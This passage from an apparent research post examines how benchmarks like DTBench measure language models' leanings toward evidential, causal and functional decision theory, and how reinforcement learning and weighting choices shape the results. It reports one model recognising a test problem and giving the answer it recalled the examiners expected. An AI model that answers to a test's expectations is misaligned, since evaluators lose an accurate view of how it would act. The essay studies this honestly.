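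| FDT agrees with EDT, against CDT | 90 | Their answer, every time |
| FDT agrees with CDT, against EDT | 12 | Their answer, 10 times |

Anthropic suggests that models may be moving towards FDT, which agrees with EDT on most of this dataset. The evidence is weak. Only 12 transcripts distinguish the two theories, all from cases where the model itself brought up FDT or a related theory, and no expert has labelled what FDT recommends on these questions.

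Another doubt is that a model may give the answer it thinks the examiner wants, as Mythos 5 may have done in one of the transcripts. The question was a version of the termite letter in which paying costs $100 million and the scandal would cost $150 million. Mythos 5 refused to pay, as FDT and CDT recommend. But the question had said that the problem came from the literature, and the model recognised it from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled their verdict and wrote, "The expected answer: No." Its refusal is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with a real letter. Anthropic accepts that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced the result.

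Results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, fit FDT less well. In the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a post about the model's system card, people who work on the dataset listed 17 questions on which the model did not fully agree with EDT. EDT and FDT give the same answer to 13 of these, so a preference for FDT can't explain the disagreement there. Only two of the 17 clearly separate FDT from ordinary EDT. In one of the 13, a relative of the smoking lesion, FDT and EDT with the tickle defence both recommend the equivalent of smoking, but Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of refraining. Opus 4.7 is a weaker model than Mythos 5 and may simply have made mistakes.

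*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked directly, each preferred FDT in 100 answers out of 100. The informal test found that the major models of early 2026 took one box in Newcomb's problem and smoked in the lesion problem. FDT recommends both choices, but so does EDT with the tickle defence. A tester would need problems like the transparent boxes to tell the two theories apart, and DTBench has only a few of those.

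### What a learner settles on

A model's answers to questions may not match how it acts after reinforcement learning, which trains a program to repeat whatever has earned it reward. Such a program can come to act as if it followed a decision theory without being told about one.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, use a version of Newcomb's problem with small payoffs. Taking one box pays 10 if the opaque box is full and 0 if it is empty, and taking both pays 15 or 5. The predictor knows the learner's policy but not what it will do in a particular round. If the learner takes one box with probability *p*, the box is full with probability *p*. The average payoffs are:

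- taking one box: 10p
- taking both: 5(1 − p) + 15p = 5 + 10p
- following the whole policy: p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

Always taking one box is the best policy and earns 10 a round. But taking both pays 5 more whatever *p* is, so the learner ends up taking both and earning 5. It compares acts under a fixed policy, and so a fixed chance of a full box, much as a CDT agent holds the contents of the box fixed. Learners that assign values to whole policies avoid this. According to Bell and colleagues, earlier work on Newcomb-like problems usually found that such learners settle on the policy with the highest expected utility as EDT calculates it.

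A small change to the predictor reverses the result even for the first kind of learner. Bell and colleagues mention in a footnote that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy. This makes it an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. With a 90% accurate predictor and the same payoffs, taking one box earns an average of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and taking both earns 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6. When the learner tries taking both, the predictor has usually foreseen it and left the box empty, so the learner settles on taking one. The same program can therefore act like a causalist or an evidentialist, depending on the version of the problem.

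This may explain why researchers report different results. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) ran standard learning algorithms on Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. They found that the algorithms reached the "maximum expected utility solution", a phrase that in discussions of Newcomb's problem usually means taking one box.

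The result also depends on how much the learner experiments. The theorem that rules out one-boxing when the predictor responds to the policy assumes that the learner never stops trying every act. If it stops, it may settle on one box because it never finds out that taking both would pay more. Some learners never settle. Bell and colleagues ran one on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent copies the learner's probabilities and a loss lowers the score ten times as much as a win raises it. The learner kept switching its favourite move, at longer and longer intervals, so its score on a test would depend partly on when the test ended.

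Their practical example is a driverless car. Suppose its maker has it drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random. Other drivers can't tell which, so they treat the car the same way every day, and careful driving looks best because it causes fewer accidents. But once drivers know that this type of car is always careful, they may cut in front of it, which lengthens its journeys and removes some of the safety benefit. The maker needs to know the effect of a policy of careful driving, which the experiment doesn't measure because it only compares individual days.

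### A reward scheme that favours defection

Language models learn from rewards too, and a training scheme can push them towards a theory that its designers never mentioned. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* tests this on Kimi K2.6, which plays prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1.

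For each problem, the experimenters collected 16 answers from the model. They graded each answer by the average number of points it would earn against the other 15, then reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those that scored below it. The grades work out as follows:

| Cooperators among the 16 | Grade for cooperating | Grade for defecting | Group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
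| 16 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In every mixed group, a defector scores 17/15 (about 1.13) points more than a cooperator. Training therefore reinforces defection until everyone defects and the average score has fallen from 1 to 0. A scheme that reinforces cooperation is just as easy to write. It would give every answer its group's average score and compare that with the averages of other groups, which are higher when more members cooperate.

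Training Kimi on a narrow game changed its stated views about decision theory in general. After 70 rounds, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 of its answers switched from favoring EDT to favoring CDT, and two switched the other way.

A reader who prefers FDT commented that FDT should probably recommend defection here too. This seems right if the agent's goal is to be reinforced. When all 16 copies cooperate, or all 16 defect, each one's score equals the group average, so training reinforces none of them. Cooperation can earn the whole group more points, but it can never lift an answer above that average. On this view the experiment rewarded defection, which Kimi probably associates with CDT from its reading, and did not reward CDT over FDT. According to the post, developers are very unlikely to train real products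 on anything so close to a twin prisoner's dilemma, and training aimed directly at a model's attitudes might easily override the effect.

Some also argue more generally that ordinary reinforcement learning encourages behaviour in line with CDT because, as Anthropic summarises the reasoning, many training methods select the actions that *cause* the model to get high reward. Mallen, in *Alex Mallen's Shortform*, builds on this argument to suggest that AI systems that seek reward will probably follow CDT. Bell and colleagues' results support the argument when the predictor responds to the policy, but not when it foresees each act.

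If a person or another model rewards the agent, their decision theory matters as well. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency*, studies an agent that tries to get the highest score from an overseer, who scores each act by its expected utility. The agent uses one decision theory to pursue the score, and the overseer uses another to calculate it. Suppose the overseer scores choices in Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, before anyone opens the box. An overseer who follows EDT awards 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both. Even a CDT agent will then take one box, because its choice causes the score. An overseer who follows CDT always awards 1,000 more for taking both, so even an EDT agent takes both. If the overseer instead waits until the agent has opened what it took and awards the amount found, the agent's own theory determines its choice.

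### How the mix of problems sets the ranking

Suppose a tester ranks decision theories by how well their followers do on a suite of only two problems. One is Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, and the other is the Newcomb Coin Toss, in which an EDT agent pays to avoid seeing a light. By Wells's figures, an EDT agent averages $900,000 in Newcomb's problem and a CDT agent averages $101,000, so EDT leads by $799,000. In the Coin Toss, the EDT agent loses $1,000 and the CDT agent gains $1,000, so EDT trails by $2,000.

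Let *q* be the share of the suite made up of Newcomb's problem. On average dollars, EDT leads if

q × $799,000 > (1 − q) × $2,000,

which is true when *q* is above about 0.25%. A single Newcomb problem among 400 is enough. Many testers would think it unfair to let one problem dominate because it involves more money, so they might divide each gap by the range of payoffs in its problem. The range is $1,001,000 in Newcomb's problem and $15,000 in the coin toss, which turns the gaps into 0.80 and 0.13. EDT then needs about 14% of the suite. If each problem simply counts as one win, it needs more than half.

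| How the tester adds up the results | Share of Newcomb's problem above which EDT leads CDT |
|---|---|
| Average dollars | 0.25% |
| Gap divided by the range of payoffs | 14% |
| One win for each problem | 50% |
| Worst payoff in each problem | EDT never leads |

The last row follows from each agent's worst possible outcomes. An EDT agent can get nothing in Newcomb's problem and lose $6,000 in the coin toss, while a CDT agent always gets at least $1,000 in Newcomb's problem and never loses more than $4,000 in the coin toss. CDT also wins at any share if the tester applies Wells's equal-opportunity condition, because that condition removes Newcomb's problem from the suite.

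The thresholds also depend on seemingly minor details. If the tester multiplies every sum in the coin toss by 1,000, each theory's recommendations stay the same, but the threshold on average dollars rises from 0.25% to 71%. Dividing by the range of payoffs prevents this, but the threshold then depends on how the tester defines the range. The $15,000 range allows for an agent that pays to avoid the light and then buys the box anyway, which no theory here recommends. If we count only payoffs that followers of EDT or CDT can get, the range is $12,000 and the threshold rises from 14% to 17%.

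The accuracy of the predictor can matter even more. EDT falls behind in the coin toss only if the predictor is right at least about 96.8% of the time. If a tester used the 90% predictor in both problems for consistency, the two theories would tie in the coin toss, and EDT would lead overall if the suite contained even one Newcomb problem.

FDT gets the best available average in both problems, so no weighting of the two can put it behind. To hurt FDT, the tester can add a problem like drnickbone's, in which the predictor fills the opaque box because a simulated FDT agent took one box. Other agents can work this out and take both. The average payoffs are then:

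| | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $900,000 | $101,000 | $900,000 |
| Newcomb Coin Toss | −$1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Simulated FDT agent | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average, with equal weights | $633,333 | $367,667 | $633,667 |

Each theory comes last in exactly one problem, so a tester who counts wins gets a three-way tie. FDT's average payoff is about $333 higher than EDT's. Giving the third problem double weight makes FDT and EDT tie, and triple weight puts EDT first. Suppose instead that the problems have equal weight but the transparent box in the third problem holds $900,000 rather than $1,000. The FDT agent still takes one box, because $1,000,000 is more than $900,000, and the others get $1,900,000. EDT now comes first, CDT second and FDT last, although every agent makes the same choices as before.

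The same arithmetic applies to the attitudes of language models. Mythos 5 gave CDT's answer in 10 of the 102 transcripts, or about 10%. This figure is low mainly because FDT agreed with CDT in only 12 transcripts. If those 12 and the other 90 each had half the weight, and Mythos 5 answered in the same way, its agreement with CDT would be 42%. Its agreement with EDT would fall from about 90% to 58%, assuming that it gave EDT's answer in the two of those 12 transcripts where it didn't give CDT's. Its agreement with FDT would fall only from 98% to 92%.

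Benchmarks that combine several abilities into one number can have the same problem. Cooper and colleagues' index gives a 20% weight to DTBench's skill questions, 20% to a test of how consistent a model's stated probabilities and preferences are, and 60% to a test of how well the model judges arguments. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 73.6 of about 91 achievable points. Fable 5 was Anthropic's best model on many other benchmarks and answered nearly all the decision theory questions correctly, but it didn't lead the index. Different weights might have changed the order.

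The decision theory questions carry 20% of the index's weight, but the ranking of the best models depends almost entirely on the other two tests. The index gives random guessing a score of 0, so 98% on a test where guessing earns 40% becomes 58/60, or about 97 points. A rival with perfect answers would gain only about 0.7 points on the whole index. Cooper and colleagues plan to retire tests that have become too easy and may adjust the weights, so the ranking could change even if the models stay the same.

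### How to design a better benchmark

Anyone who builds a benchmark has to choose how to measure success and which problems to treat as fair, and the benchmark's report should state both choices. Otherwise, readers can't tell what "EDT scored higher" means or whether Newcomb's problem was excluded as unfair. A company should base its measure of success on what its agent is for.

The tester should also say how agents enter each problem, as Demski demands. That means specifying when the prediction takes place, what the predictor examines and how often an agent makes each possible observation. Bell and colleagues' two versions of Newcomb's problem show how much can depend on these details.

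A tester can give a language model Newcomb's problem by running a second copy on the same prompt and putting $1 million in the opaque box if that copy takes one box. Suppose the model's answers vary at random and it takes one box 70% of the time. The box is then full in 70% of rounds, whatever the first copy does. Rounds in which the first copy takes one box earn an average of $700,000 and rounds in which it takes both earn $701,000, so a tester who compares rounds will conclude that two-boxing pays. But the model averages $700,300 across all rounds, while a model that took one box only 10% of the time would average $100,900, so comparing models favours one-boxing. Engineers usually treat the amount of randomness as a technical detail, but it changes which problem the model faces. If the tester removes the randomness, both copies always answer alike, and comparing rounds no longer favours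 two-boxing.

The tester should also record exactly what is being tested. Fable 5 refused some of the questions in Cooper and colleagues' index, and they used Opus 5's answers in those cases. They disclose this, but the score reflects both models' answers.

Benchmarks should report results separately for each class of problem, because a total hides how much weight each class received. A sensible division would separate problems where the agent learns nothing before it chooses, such as Newcomb's, from those where what it sees depends on a prediction of its response, such as the transparent boxes and Bomb. The second class needs separate scores for before and after the agent sees the evidence. Sequences of choices, like the Newcomb Coin Toss, and problems that simulate the follower of a particular theory should each have their own class. A company that expects its agents to meet many copies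 and few simulators can then apply its own weights, which it could not do with only an average.

A suite also needs problems on which each theory does worse than a rival. Weatherson points out that almost any two theories can each beat the other somewhere, so if FDT, say, never loses in a suite, its author has left out the problems where it would. DTBench doesn't grade theories by their winnings, but it has a similar gap, because so few of its attitude questions separate EDT from FDT. The dataset's team is tentatively planning to add questions that measure updatelessness on its own. They think it would be harder to separate FDT from an updateless version of EDT, because people disagree about which cases divide the two. Including one losing problem for each theory lets readers see how the ranking changes when they change the weights, though it doesn't make the suite neutral, as the three-problem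 example shows.

Some of these problems can come from machine learning. In *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) propose testing agents in a battery of environments that simulate them and respond to what they would do. One environment rewards an agent for ignoring its past rewards, that is, for acting as it would have if they had all been zero, and punishes it otherwise. This environment meets the behaviour-only condition if hypothetical behaviour counts, but not if only real behaviour does, so a tester who includes it has to choose a reading. Alexander and colleagues estimate an agent's ability to reflect on itself from its average performance across the battery, so their measure also depends on which environments are included.

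Testers should measure a model's skill at decision theory separately from its attitude toward particular theories. A model that understands EDT perfectly but rejects it shouldn't lose marks for skill, and one that always picks EDT's answer without understanding why shouldn't gain any. DTBench measures the two separately, but some of its attitude questions also depend on other things. One asks whether an assistant must warn Alice after noticing that a program she has written will train an agent to behave more like a follower of CDT than of EDT. Opus 4.7 answered no four times out of four. DTBench counts this as CDT's answer, but a committed evidentialist might also say no, perhaps because Alice never asked about decision theory. Such questions, which the dataset's team calls "confounded", accounted for 16 of the answers in which Opus 4.7 departed at least partly from EDT.

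A tester can still measure skill on disputed questions by asking a model to judge the arguments instead of the conclusion. Epoch AI describes a test of this kind, LMCA, in which models rate 1,461 objections to 560 short position texts and are scored on how closely their ratings match those of experts. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the objections, so the test may partly reward agreement with her taste, although other researchers who rated some of them agreed with her fairly well. The consistency test in Cooper and colleagues' index avoids this problem. It checks, for example, that a model never gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. An evidentialist and a causalist can meet this requirement equally well.

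Finally, a benchmark should compare a model's answers with its actions, because a small change to a question can change the answer. Before training, Kimi never agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma was irrational, and afterwards it agreed 18 times out of 20. But when the experimenters asked whether LessWrong, whose members mostly favour cooperation, recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, Kimi answered no all 20 times, both before and after training. A tester who asked only the second question would have concluded that training had no effect.

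A language model can fail to act on its own predictions, even in a very simple game. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, predicted the opponent's move correctly 97% of the time. A player who acted on those predictions would have scored about 0.05 points a round less than perfect play. The model itself fell short by 0.97, roughly the same as choosing at random. A simple program that learned from experience which move scored best fell short by only 0.08. The same kind of test would suit today's far more capable models. A tester could ask a model which decision theory it accepts and what its copy will do, then have it play against that copy for points, without mentioning Newcomb or saying that the problem comes from the literature.
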